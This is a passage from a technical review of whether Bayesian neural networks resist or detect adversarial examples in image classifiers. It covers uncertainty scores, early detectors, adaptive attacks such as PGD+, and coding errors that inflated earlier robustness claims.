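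The left-hand side is the *predictive entropy*. The first term on the right is the *expected entropy*, which is the average uncertainty of the individual sampled networks. The remainder $I$ is the *mutual information* between the label and the weights, or how much we expect to learn about the weights from the input's label. It measures epistemic uncertainty and is zero when all the sampled networks make the same prediction.

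Two pairs of sampled networks can have the same predictive entropy for opposite reasons:

| Probability of class 1 in each network | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The first pair contradict each other, as networks might on an input unlike the training data. The second pair agree that the input is ambiguous, like a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. A detector based on predictive entropy would reject both inputs, even though the ambiguous digit may not have been attacked.

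Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, show the difference between predictive entropy and mutual information by blending pairs of MNIST digits. Blends made in an autoencoder's compressed representation still looked like handwriting, while pixel-by-pixel blends looked unlike any digit. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds wherever the class was unclear, but mutual information peaked on the pixel blends and stayed roughly constant on the natural-looking ones. Some detectors instead use the variance of the predicted probabilities, which Smith and Gal show is proportional to the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information.

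An attacker can keep mutual information low by making the model confident in the wrong class. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the expected entropy. The expected entropy is never negative, so mutual information can't exceed the predictive entropy. If an attacker raises the averaged probability of the wrong class to 0.99 in a two-class problem, the predictive entropy falls to 0.056, so the mutual information is at most 0.056. Ordinary attacks already push towards confident wrong answers, so they can lower the detector's score even when the attacker doesn't know that there is a detector.

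### The detection procedure

A detector based on the posterior works as follows:

1. Before deployment, compute the uncertainty score for clean images that were not used in training, and choose a threshold that, say, 5% of them exceed.
2. For each new input, draw $S$ weight settings from the posterior or its approximation and run the input through each network.
3. Average the class probabilities and compute the score.
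4. If the score is above the threshold, reject the input. Otherwise return the most probable class.

*Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee, 2020) describes methods that detect unfamiliar inputs in the same way, by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Common scores include the highest class probability, the predictive entropy and the mutual information. For a single ordinary network, the mutual information is always zero, but the other two scores are still available. A BNN therefore has to detect more attacks than that network does to justify its extra computation.

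Mitros and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the *AUC*, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. For attacks, it equals the probability that a random attacked input gets a higher score than a random clean one. A detector that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. An AUC below 0.5 means attacked inputs tend to score lower than clean ones.

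A detector with a respectable AUC can still have a low detection rate. Suppose the scores of clean and attacked inputs both follow normal distributions with the same spread. A threshold that rejects 5% of clean inputs would catch about 22% of attacks with an AUC of 0.73, and about 67% with an AUC of 0.93.

### An idealised model with no adversarial examples

*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) gives a theoretical reason to expect detection to work. It proves that a BNN satisfying two conditions has no adversarial examples, if only confident mistakes count as adversarial. If "confident" means a probability above 0.9, this definition includes a meaningless image that the model classifies with probability 0.95 but excludes a perturbed image that it misclassifies with probability 0.7.

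Their proof covers a two-class problem in which every network in the posterior gives each training image's correct class a probability of 1. The conditions are:

- **Invariance.** The model's output stays the same under every transformation that leaves the label unchanged, such as a small shift of a photograph. Each training image then also represents all its transformed versions.
- **Uncertainty away from the data.** Outside small balls around the training images and their transformed versions, the mutual information is greater than 0.325, the entropy of a prediction of 0.9.

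The predicted probability of the correct class changes continuously with the input and equals 1 at a training image, so it stays above 0.9 within some ball around that image. A perturbation that stays inside the ball cannot change the predicted class. Outside all the balls, the mutual information exceeds 0.325, so the predictive entropy does too. A two-class prediction with that much entropy must lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Every input therefore gets either the correct class or a low-confidence prediction.

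The invariance condition keeps the model useful, because without it a model could avoid adversarial examples by rejecting everything except near-copies of its training images. Gal and Smith illustrate the condition with a dataset from *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), in which a classifier must decide which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres a point lies on. If rotating the input never changes a model's output, one training point per sphere covers the entire sphere. They acknowledge that the right transformations are very difficult to specify for photographs.

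The theorem depends mainly on the uncertainty condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Gal and Smith say they have not proved that such a BNN exists, and no continuous model can meet the condition as they state it. At the outer edge of the balls the model is still at least 90% confident, so its predictive entropy is at most 0.325, yet the condition requires mutual information above 0.325 at the same point. Lowering the required mutual information outside the balls to 0.199 fixes this. Confidence there then stays below 95%, so the theorem rules out wrong answers above 95% confidence instead of 90%.

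A more serious problem is that the posterior of a real image classifier may not come close to meeting even the repaired condition. The condition fails wherever an attack works through well-determined weights, because the sampled networks then agree on the wrong class. The theorem also doesn't specify how large the balls are. If they are smaller than the perturbation budget, an attacker can push a recognisable image out of its ball and force the system to reject it, which is enough if the goal is only to disrupt the service.

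#### Tests with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

To test the argument, Gal and Smith needed images whose probability under the data distribution they knew. They trained an autoencoder that represents each MNIST digit by two numbers, and kept the digits 0, 1 and 4. They then defined a probability density over the pairs of numbers and decoded 5,000 samples from it into training images.

First, they attacked an ordinary network and found that the density of the images fell as the attack made them adversarial. Then they sampled a BNN with HMC and computed its mutual information on images decoded from a regular grid of number pairs. The mutual information was high where the density was low. Together, these results suggest that a good posterior will be uncertain about attacked images. But the second result covers only images that the decoder can produce, which vary in two dimensions, while an attacker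 can change each of the 784 pixels.

They also attacked the BNN directly with the *momentum iterative method* (MIM), which is related to PGD but accumulates gradients from earlier steps. For comparison, they added random noise of the same size. The table shows the share of images whose predicted class changed and the average predictive entropy, which has a maximum of 1.10 for three classes.

| Budget and change | BNN: class changed | BNN: entropy | Ordinary network: class changed | Ordinary network: entropy |
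|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, attack | 14% | 0.47 | 52% | 0.45 |
| 0.1, noise | 10% | 0.33 | 3% | 0.06 |
| 0.2, attack | 32% | 0.59 | 97% | 0.03 |
| 0.2, noise | 23% | 0.53 | 3% | 0.08 |

At the larger budget, the ordinary network was almost always wrong and almost certain of its answers, while the BNN was wrong less often and much less certain. However, random noise changed the BNN's answers far more often than the ordinary network's, which fits the finding by Izmailov and colleagues that posterior averages can do badly on noisy images. Noise also raised the BNN's entropy nearly as much as the attack did, so a detector with a threshold between the entropies of clean and attacked images would probably reject many noisy ones.

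The attack was not a demanding test. It estimated each gradient from a single new posterior sample, which gives only a noisy version of the weaker averaged-gradient attack. It was also designed only to change the class, not to keep the uncertainty low.

Gal and Smith used knowledge of the uncertainty to attack Monte Carlo dropout. On ordinary MNIST, they searched the two-number representation of the images for "holes", regions far from the training data where dropout's mutual information was close to zero but HMC's was not. They decoded points in these holes into meaningless images that the dropout network classified confidently. The attack needs only the model's reported uncertainty, not its gradients. An ensemble of dropout networks trained from different random starts filled some of the holes. On photographs of cats and dogs, an ensemble of five raised the AUC for detecting a gradient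 attack from 0.63 to 0.77.

### The early detectors

Several groups had tried using uncertainty to detect attacked inputs before this theory appeared. The attacks they tested against are weak by today's standards, and most were not designed to evade the detector.

#### Dropout variance and density

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) used logistic regression to combine two scores into a detector of attacked inputs. The first score was the variance of a network's predictions over 50 dropout passes. The second was a density estimate, which measured how close the input came to training images of its predicted class in the network's last hidden layer. When clean and randomly noisy images both counted as harmless, the detector had an AUC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

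They used FGSM and two versions of the *basic iterative method* (BIM), a forerunner of PGD. One version stopped as soon as the predicted class changed, and the other continued well past that point. They also used JSMA, which changes selected pixels by a fixed amount, and an attack by Carlini and Wagner designed to change few pixels. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, comparing each attacked image with its original.

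| Attack | Variance rose | Density fell | AUC of combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.722 |
| BIM, stopping at the class change | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.811 |
| BIM, continuing | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.954 |
| JSMA | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.915 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.922 |

The two BIM results show how easily an attacker can defeat the variance score. An image that has barely crossed into the wrong class sits near the boundary, where small changes to the network alter the prediction, so its variance is high. When the attack continued past this point, the variance fell below that of the original image in almost every case. The density score caught these images, so the combined detector still scored well.

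None of the attacks accounted for either score, but Feinman and colleagues trained the detector on examples of the same attacks they used to test it. Feng and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner soon broke the detector.

#### Four approximate posteriors

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared four approximate posteriors on MNIST, including VI with independent weights and Monte Carlo dropout. They attacked each with FGSM, using the gradient of the loss on the prediction averaged over 100 samples. This is the right gradient for a BNN, but FGSM takes only one step. Accuracy fell quickly as the attack grew stronger, while the predictive entropy and mutual information rose. The *variation ratio*, the share of sampled networks whose predicted class differs from the most common one, also rose.

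They concluded that BNNs could be used to build a detector, but they gave no detection rate or AUC. A rise in average uncertainty is not enough for detection, because the scores of clean and attacked images may still overlap heavily. The attack also did not try to keep uncertainty low.

Some of their other results point to problems. Plots of confidence against mutual information looked alike for images attacked with a budget of 0.5 (half the full intensity range) and images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. A detector could perhaps flag both, but would have difficulty distinguishing an attack from noise produced by a bad camera. One approximate posterior, trained with *probabilistic backpropagation*, gave highly confident predictions for some images of pure noise. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) also reports that dropout uncertainty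 separated attacked digits from clean ones, but warns that adversarial inputs needed much more research.

#### Mutual information on photographs

Smith and Gal moved to larger images, classifying photographs of cats and dogs with a pre-trained ResNet. They added dropout only before a new final layer and made 20 passes per image. Clean and noisy photographs made up the harmless class. At a budget of 10/255, the results for the dropout network were as follows:

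| Attack | Predicted class changed | AUC, predictive entropy | AUC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 91.7% | 0.069 | 0.708 |
| One-step gradient attack | 54.7% | 0.480 | 0.529 |
| MIM | 90.7% | 0.053 | 0.661 |

An AUC of 0.053 means that a random attacked image had lower entropy than a random harmless one about 95% of the time. Flagging unusually confident predictions would have worked well against this attack, but an attacker could evade that rule by stopping as soon as the class changed. Mutual information did better, reaching its highest AUC of 0.733 at half the budget. Under the normal-distribution assumption, a detector with that AUC would still miss over three quarters of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate.

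The model was also a limited test of Bayesian uncertainty because all the sampled networks shared the same convolutional layers and differed only in how they used the resulting features. If an attack made a cat's features look like a dog's, the networks would disagree little. The attacker had full access to the dropout network but tried only to change its predicted class. Feng and colleagues later found that even the modest success of mutual information came from coding errors.

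#### An attack on the averaged confidence

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, set up the cleanest early test. They applied logistic regression on the squared coordinates to the two-spheres problem in 500 dimensions, with 1,000 training points. This model can represent the correct boundary and is small enough for accurate posterior sampling by *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), the family of methods that includes HMC.

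The attacker could search an entire sphere for the point with the highest averaged probability of the wrong class. There was no separate detector, but in a two-class problem the predictive entropy depends only on this averaged probability. Once the wrong class has a probability above 0.5, raising it further also lowers the entropy, so the attack directly targeted a score that a detector would use.

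The last column of the table shows the wrong-class probability at the same attacked points for a second, independent set of samples or models.

| Method | Average probability of the true class on ordinary test points | Highest wrong-class probability found | With new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
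| VI | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| MCMC | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| MCMC, prior with a shared mean | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

The MAP estimate gave confident predictions everywhere, including where it was wrong. With MCMC, rejecting every prediction below 60% confidence would have caught every mistake the attacker found. The Laplace approximation was useless for detecting attacks because its predictions were just as uncertain on ordinary points. Its Gaussian was much too wide for a posterior that is flat around its peak.

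The attack mostly failed against a second set of MCMC samples, so it had relied on the particular 1,000 samples used to build it. Drawing new samples for each prediction would therefore help in this problem, at least until the attacker optimised over many more samples. Training a new bootstrap ensemble gave no such protection, because the weaknesses came from the training method and reappeared in every new ensemble.

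The last row comes from a prior that draws all the weights from a Gaussian with a common, unknown mean. In the correct solution all the weights are equal, so this prior favours the sphere's symmetry without imposing it. The BNN became fully confident on ordinary points, and the attacker found no point that it misclassified. The result supports Gal and Smith's emphasis on invariance, but Bekasov and Murray chose the prior because they already knew the correct solution. They expect the choice of prior to matter even more in deeper networks.

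#### Later claims

Later attacks that target the uncertainty estimate have defeated uncertainty-based detectors in experiments by Feng and colleagues and in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), but researchers still propose such detectors. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that dropout uncertainty rose sharply under FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks on a classifier of face photographs, and recommends using it to flag anomalous inputs in deployment.

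*USAD* (2026) builds uncertainty into a statistical detector and reports near-perfect scores at larger attack budgets. At the smallest budget, the detector scored 0.748 out of 1 against AutoAttack but 0.196 against BIM. AutoAttack was much easier to detect even though it reduces a classifier's accuracy more, so an attack's success against a classifier is a poor guide to how well it tests a detector.

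### Judging a detector

The AUC measures only detection, not whether the classifier's answers are right. Feng and colleagues measure the whole system with *average selective accuracy*. They rank a test set of half clean and half attacked inputs by uncertainty and reject the most uncertain 0%, 1% and so on up to 99%. They measure accuracy on the remaining inputs at each level, then average the results.

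Suppose that half the inputs are attacked, and that the classifier gets every clean input right and every attacked input wrong. A detector that rejects inputs at random leaves accuracy on the remaining inputs at 50% on average. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked inputs first, so accuracy reaches 100% once it has rejected half the inputs. The worst detector rejects all the clean inputs first, so accuracy falls to zero.

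Feng and colleagues give 87.5% as the best possible score and 12.5% as the worst, which assumes that accuracy changes along a straight line. In fact it follows a curve. Once a perfect detector has rejected a fraction $r$ of the inputs, the accuracy on the rest is $0.5/(1-r)$, and its score is

$$\int_0^{0.5} \frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr + 0.5 \;=\; 0.847$$

The exact limits are therefore about 84.7% and 15.3%. The difference matters when a reported score is close to the minimum, because a score of 15.3% already means complete failure.

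Average selective accuracy also rises when a classifier resists the attack. If the classifier gets 40% of attacked inputs right, rejecting inputs at random gives a score of 70%. A score above 50% is therefore evidence of detection only if it is also above the accuracy with no rejections.

#### Rare attacks and repeated attempts

A test set that is half attacked also gives a misleading picture of how a detector would perform in use, where attacks may be rare. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is attacked, and that the detector catches 95% of attacks and rejects 5% of clean inputs. In a million inputs, the numbers would be:

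| | Inputs | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 49,995 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are correct, or about 0.2%. If half the inputs in a test set were attacked, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct in deployment, the detector could reject only about one clean input in 10,500 while catching 95% of attacks. An AUC does not show whether a detector can do that, because it averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates, including ones too high for any operator to accept.

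Whether 50,000 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after a rejection. A user can easily take another photograph, but having a specialist review each rejected image would be expensive. There will be more false alarms if real inputs are noisier than the clean images used to set the threshold, because noise also raises uncertainty.

The 5% of attacks that get through can matter more than they seem to, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of escaping detection, an attacker who makes 14 attempts has a better than even chance of getting at least one image through. An attacker who can compute the uncertainty score can search for an image that passes before submitting anything.

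## What happens when the attack is designed for the Bayesian model?

An attacker who knows that a system rejects uncertain inputs can look for one that it misclassifies with low uncertainty. Let $L$ be the loss of the posterior average and $U$ the detector's score, such as the predictive entropy. Instead of maximising the loss alone, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; L(x+\eta,\, y) - \lambda\, U(x+\eta)$$

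where $\lambda$ sets how much low uncertainty matters compared with a wrong answer. The score is a differentiable function of the image, just as the averaged prediction is, so PGD works here too. Researchers call an attack *adaptive* if it takes the defence into account in this way. Most of the early claims for BNNs rested on attacks that were not adaptive, and some rested on attacks that did not work properly.

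### The first adaptive attacks

Feng and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner broke the dropout detector built by Feinman and his co-authors, along with most other detectors of the time, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

Dropout only roughly approximates a posterior, so the approximation could have caused the failure. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse et al., 2018) made that explanation less likely by attacking both the accuracy and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier, the infinite-width limit of a BNN. Its posterior still needs some approximation for classification, but less than a deep network's does. Bortolussi and colleagues argue that BNNs resist attacks on their predictions, but even they accept that these two papers showed uncertainty-based detectors to be easy to fool.

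There is also a theoretical reason to be suspicious of strong detection claims. Feng and colleagues cite a proof by Florian Tramèr (2022) that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. Suppose that a detector accepts a clean image $x_0$, and that within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x_0$ it rejects every image that the classifier gets wrong. We can turn this detector into a robust classifier for a budget of $\epsilon/2$:

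1. Given an input $x$, search the ball of radius $\epsilon/2$ around it for any image that the detector accepts.
2. Return the class of that image.

If $x$ is $x_0$ changed by at most $\epsilon/2$, then $x_0$ lies in the ball, so the search finds at least one input. Any input it finds is within $\epsilon$ of $x_0$, so its class is correct. The result is qualified with "nearly" because the search could take impractically long. But a detector that held for 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 16/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, where the best networks now reach about 75%.

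### Errors that weakened the attacks

Feng and colleagues set out to re-examine every paper that claimed adversarial robustness for BNNs, had public code and had not already been refuted. They found four: Smith and Gal's paper on detection, the two papers on the cancellation theorem, and a 2021 paper by Zhang and co-authors that adds a penalty to BNN training. At least two other papers with similar claims had released no code.

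All four implementations applied the softmax function twice. An ordinary network passes its raw outputs to the attack software, which applies the softmax and then takes the logarithm. A BNN has to apply the softmax before it averages, so it passes on probabilities. Standard software then treats these as raw outputs and applies the softmax again. With ten classes, a probability of 1 for the correct class becomes $e/(e+9) = 0.23$, and a probability of 0 becomes at least 0.09. The loss can therefore vary only between 1.46 and 2.46, instead of from zero to infinity. This shrinks its gradient. The gradient's direction can also change, because the loss now also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes.

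This error must have done more damage in some cases than in others. With two classes, both versions of the loss fall whenever the correct class's probability rises, so their gradients have the same sign and FGSM takes the same step, apart from rounding. Smith and Gal's classifier only distinguished cats from dogs, so other errors probably mattered more there.

The code for the cancellation papers also averaged the sampled networks' gradients instead of differentiating the loss of their averaged prediction, which can give the attacker the wrong direction. Zhang and co-authors' code used the gradient of a single randomly chosen network. It also set PGD's step size to 10,000 or more, where the usual step is smaller than the budget. Every step therefore moved each intensity to an edge of its permitted range, so the attack could not make the small corrections that distinguish PGD from FGSM.

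Limited numerical precision also hid adversarial examples. If a network's raw output is 150 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the softmax gives each of the others a probability of about $e^{-150}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient and its sign are then exactly zero, so FGSM returns the original image unchanged, and the image counts as having survived an attack. To restore the gradients, Feng and colleagues divided the raw outputs by 100 while computing the attack. They then tested the resulting images on the original, unscaled network, so the adversarial examples they found are valid for the network that the papers had called robust.

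Smith and Gal's detection experiment had two further problems. A ResNet contains *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale the activity of its units. These layers use the mean and variance of the current batch of images during training, and should use fixed values afterwards. The code left these layers in training mode and ran the clean, attacked and noisy photographs in separate batches. Each photograph's uncertainty therefore depended on the others in its batch, which gave the detector information about the batch that a deployed detector would not have.

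The code also clipped the noisy photographs to intensities between 0 and 1, although the scale ran to 255. This removed nearly all their content and left them looking very similar, so their mutual information was very low. Since noisy photographs counted as harmless, their low scores made the detector look good.

### What the corrected attacks found

The table compares the MNIST accuracies reported for the BNNs in the cancellation papers with those Feng and colleagues measured after fixing the code, at a budget of 0.3.

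| Model and attack | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| VI, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| VI, PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The original results already had a warning sign: PGD, the stronger attack, fooled both BNNs slightly less often than FGSM did. In the corrected results for VI, the model still classified half the images correctly under the one-step FGSM attack but fewer than one in a thousand under PGD, so testing with a one-step attack is not enough.

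The defence by Zhang and co-authors was weak against PGD even before the correction. At a budget of 0.16, where they had claimed the largest benefit, its accuracy was 11.38% under the old attack and 4.22% under the repaired one. Feng and colleagues also found the double softmax and the averaged gradients in code for a method of training BNNs with robustness guarantees. In that work, an HMC network on Fashion-MNIST had appeared to keep 40% accuracy under attack, but the true figure would have been about 6%.

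With the code corrected, the cats and dogs experiment showed no sign that uncertainty could detect attacks. Selective accuracy stayed flat or fell as the system rejected more inputs, and mutual information did no better than predictive entropy. Feng and colleagues did not recompute the AUC, so there is no corrected value to compare with Smith and Gal's. They also tried a stronger attack, which first fooled the network with dropout switched off and then lowered the dropout network's uncertainty. This attack cut accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector.

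All of this shows that the earlier evidence was bad, but not that BNNs are vulnerable. To test that, Feng and colleagues trained their own BNNs using four approximations to the posterior, and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD on the averaged prediction. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Model | MNIST, 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
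|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.57% | 6.73% | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.52% | 5.37% | 4.23% |
| VI | 0.64% | 5.50% | 5.25% |
| Function-space VI | 0.60% | 5.45% | 5.18% |
| Ordinary network | 1.10% | 8.02% | 4.74% |

The ordinary network did slightly better than every BNN on the two easier datasets and about the same on CIFAR-10. These results give no evidence that a posterior helps at standard attack budgets. All of the models scored below the 10% expected from random guessing.

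Standard attack budgets are chosen to break ordinary networks completely, which could hide a modest advantage for BNNs at smaller budgets. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks over a range of smaller budgets. Robust accuracy varied a lot with the random seed and the training settings, and they saw no marked advantage for BNNs. This result is weaker than the one in the table because large variation makes a small advantage hard to see.

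### Attacking accuracy and uncertainty together

Feng and colleagues used a two-stage attack, which they call PGD+, to evade detection. The first 40 steps change the BNN's predicted class. The next 40 start from the resulting image and reduce the predictive entropy, without leaving the epsilon-ball around the original image. The order matters because reducing the entropy of the original image would mostly make the model more confident in the correct class. Once the image is misclassified, the same steps make the model more confident in its mistake. The attacker can use the BNN's prediction on the original image in place of the true label. In their tests, PGD+ worked better than 80 steps aimed at accuracy alone or at a weighted sum of the two goals.

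The table gives average selective accuracy, for which complete failure is about 15%, chance about 50% and perfect detection about 85%.

| Model | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | Fashion-MNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.16% | 60.16% | 41.30% | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.58% | 27.33% | 28.89% | 19.73% |
| VI | 35.28% | 20.28% | 24.92% | 19.89% |
| Function-space VI | 38.79% | 17.52% | 24.17% | 20.09% |

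Even plain PGD, which does not try to evade a detector, brought three of the four methods well below chance on MNIST. Their uncertainty led the system to reject clean images and keep attacked ones. Under FGSM, however, every method scored between 62% and 89%, so testing only with FGSM would have suggested that detection works.

HMC on MNIST is an exception. Feng and colleagues write that all methods failed and came close to the minimum score, but HMC scored 60.16%, about 10 points above chance. Its robust accuracy was under 1%, so the score can't come from resisting the attack, and HMC's uncertainty must have helped to identify attacked digits.

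I would not rely much on this result. On Fashion-MNIST the score was below chance. To save memory, the HMC network was also trained on only 10,000 of MNIST's 60,000 images, and a posterior fitted to less data is more uncertain away from that data. The paper gives no such score for an ordinary network, which also has a predictive entropy, so we can't tell whether averaging over a posterior helped. Still, HMC did better than the other three methods on both datasets, as we would expect if better approximations to the posterior make attacks easier to detect.

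The same kind of attack works on inputs that belong to no known class. BNNs are often used to flag such inputs, for instance clothing shown to a digit classifier. Feng and colleagues perturbed only the unfamiliar images, to make the BNN more certain about them. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the selective accuracy of all three CIFAR-10 models fell from between 77% and 81% to about 15%, because the system rejected the photographs it had been trained to recognise and accepted the house numbers. HMC again had the highest selective accuracy on MNIST, at 47.16%, but this was no better than rejecting inputs at random.

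### The result that is still in dispute

The final version of Bortolussi and colleagues' paper still reports large advantages for BNNs. The table shows the share of test images on which each attack failed, at a budget of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for Fashion-MNIST.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy without attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% |
| MNIST, VI | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% |
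| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VI | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% |

Feng and colleagues re-ran and refuted the earlier results of 97.0% and 93.8%, not these. The final version comes with a different code repository and does not discuss their criticism. The experiments also differ in nearly every respect, as a comparison of the two HMC tests on MNIST shows.

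| | Bortolussi and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One hidden layer, 512 units | Four-layer convolutional network |
| Budget | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| PGD steps | 15 | 40 |
| Gradient | Average over sampled networks | Loss of the averaged prediction |
| Sampled networks per step | 50 | 10 |
| HMC under PGD | 86.4% | 0.57% |
| Ordinary network under PGD | 33.4% | 1.10% |

The smaller budget explains some of the gap, since even the ordinary network still classified a third of its images correctly at 0.1, but it can't explain why HMC did so much better than that network in the same experiment.

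Part of the difference between 33.4% and 86.4% could come from the attack rather than the models. The paper's formulas still average the gradients of the sampled networks, which weakens the attack on the BNNs. An ordinary network has only one gradient, so averaging changes nothing and the attack keeps its full strength. Measuring how much this contributes to the difference would require running the correct attack on the same networks.

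The measure may also overstate HMC's robustness. The paper defines an adversarial example as an input on which the prediction changes, so an image that the model misclassifies the same way before and after the attack would count as a failed attack. HMC misclassified 8.6% of the clean images. If all of them were counted as failed attacks, its robust accuracy is 77.8%.

Bortolussi and colleagues also trained more than 1,000 networks with different settings and found that the more accurate HMC networks were also more robust, whereas ordinary networks showed the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But they measured robustness as the average change in the output probabilities under FGSM. Very confident networks can have outputs so extreme that the gradient vanishes, which would produce the same correlation without any robustness.

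ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by changing the input slightly and comparing the model's outputs, was also much less effective against the BNNs. This is better evidence because ZOO often works on models with masked gradients. But it would still fail if the outputs were saturated, since a small change in the input would then leave the computed probabilities exactly the same. The test also used different budgets for HMC, VI and ordinary training, so it doesn't measure the size of the BNNs' advantage.

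However, Feng and colleagues report that a 2021 doctoral thesis by Arno Blaas compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found no difference in robustness. I think HMC may still have a real but smaller advantage at a budget of 0.1, and I would treat 86.4% as a loose upper bound.

#### Did either group sample the posterior?

Both groups say they sampled their networks with HMC, but their samplers had very different settings. HMC produces each new draw by giving the weights a random push and following their motion for several small steps. Feng and colleagues used 20 steps of size 0.001. If the pushes have unit variance, as is usual, a weight along an unconstrained direction moves by about $20 \times 0.001 = 0.02$ per draw. These moves are independent, so over 100 draws the weight drifts by about $0.02 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.2$. With a prior standard deviation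 of 1, the draws would cover only a small part of the range the posterior allows.

Bortolussi and colleagues also used 20 steps, but of size 0.025, which gives a movement of about 0.5 per draw. Their 250 draws could cover the whole range several times.

The case for BNNs depends on variation along the unconstrained directions. A chain that barely moves is close to a single network and should be about as easy to attack. So the 0.57% is good evidence about HMC as it can practically be run on a convolutional network, but weaker evidence about the exact posterior. Feng and colleagues leave open how larger networks would behave under HMC. Neither side disputes the cancellation theorem, which concerns exact inference at infinite width.

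### Steering the whole predictive distribution

PGD+ uses a heuristic to lower uncertainty. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) gives a more general method, in which the attacker picks a target distribution $\pi_A(y)$ and perturbs the input to bring the posterior average prediction as close to it as possible. For a classifier, the attacker can make the model certain by choosing a target that puts all its probability on one class, or uncertain by choosing one that spreads it evenly across classes. The method also works for regression, where the target could be a normal distribution with twice the mean and four times the variance of the original prediction.

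Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Its gradient with respect to the input is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_A}\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\nabla_x\, p(y \mid x, w)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big]}\right]$$

where $w$ follows the posterior. The difficulty is the ratio. An attacker who estimates the top and the bottom from the same few sampled networks gets an answer that is wrong on average, even after repeating the estimate many times. In the extreme case of one network per estimate, the ratio becomes the gradient of that network's own log-probability, and averaging many such estimates gives exactly the averaged gradient that Feng and colleagues objected to.

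The paper removes the bias with multi-level Monte Carlo. Each doubling of the number of sampled networks improves the estimate, so the exact answer equals a rough estimate plus an infinite series of ever smaller corrections, one for each doubling. The attacker picks one correction at random, computes it, and divides it by the probability of having picked it. On average, this gives the sum of the whole series with a finite amount of computation. The technique is useful against a BNN that draws fresh weights for every prediction, whose randomness might otherwise seem to protect it. An attacker facing a fixed list of 100 networks doesn't need it, because they can compute the ratio over all of them.

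The experiments are small, but they show what an attacker can do to a model that predicts a distribution rather than only a class. In one, a BNN predicts wine quality from 11 chemical measurements, and the attacker tries to raise both the predicted quality and the uncertainty. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.7 raised the predicted probability that the quality exceeded 7.5 from almost zero to above 0.9.

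Keeping the model secret gave little protection. In a related test on the same wine data, the attacker tried to push the wine's predicted market value from 1.4 to 3. An attacker who knew the training data but not the network's architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything. An attacker with only a third of the data still got within about 0.73 of the target.

Raising uncertainty was harder with plenty of data. In Bayesian linear regression with 700 training points, nearly all the uncertainty comes from noise in the targets, which the attacker cannot change by moving the input. With only ten points, the attack raised uncertainty by pushing inputs away from the data, as in the two-weight model, but a small budget could not move an input from the middle of the data far enough to double the spread of the prediction.

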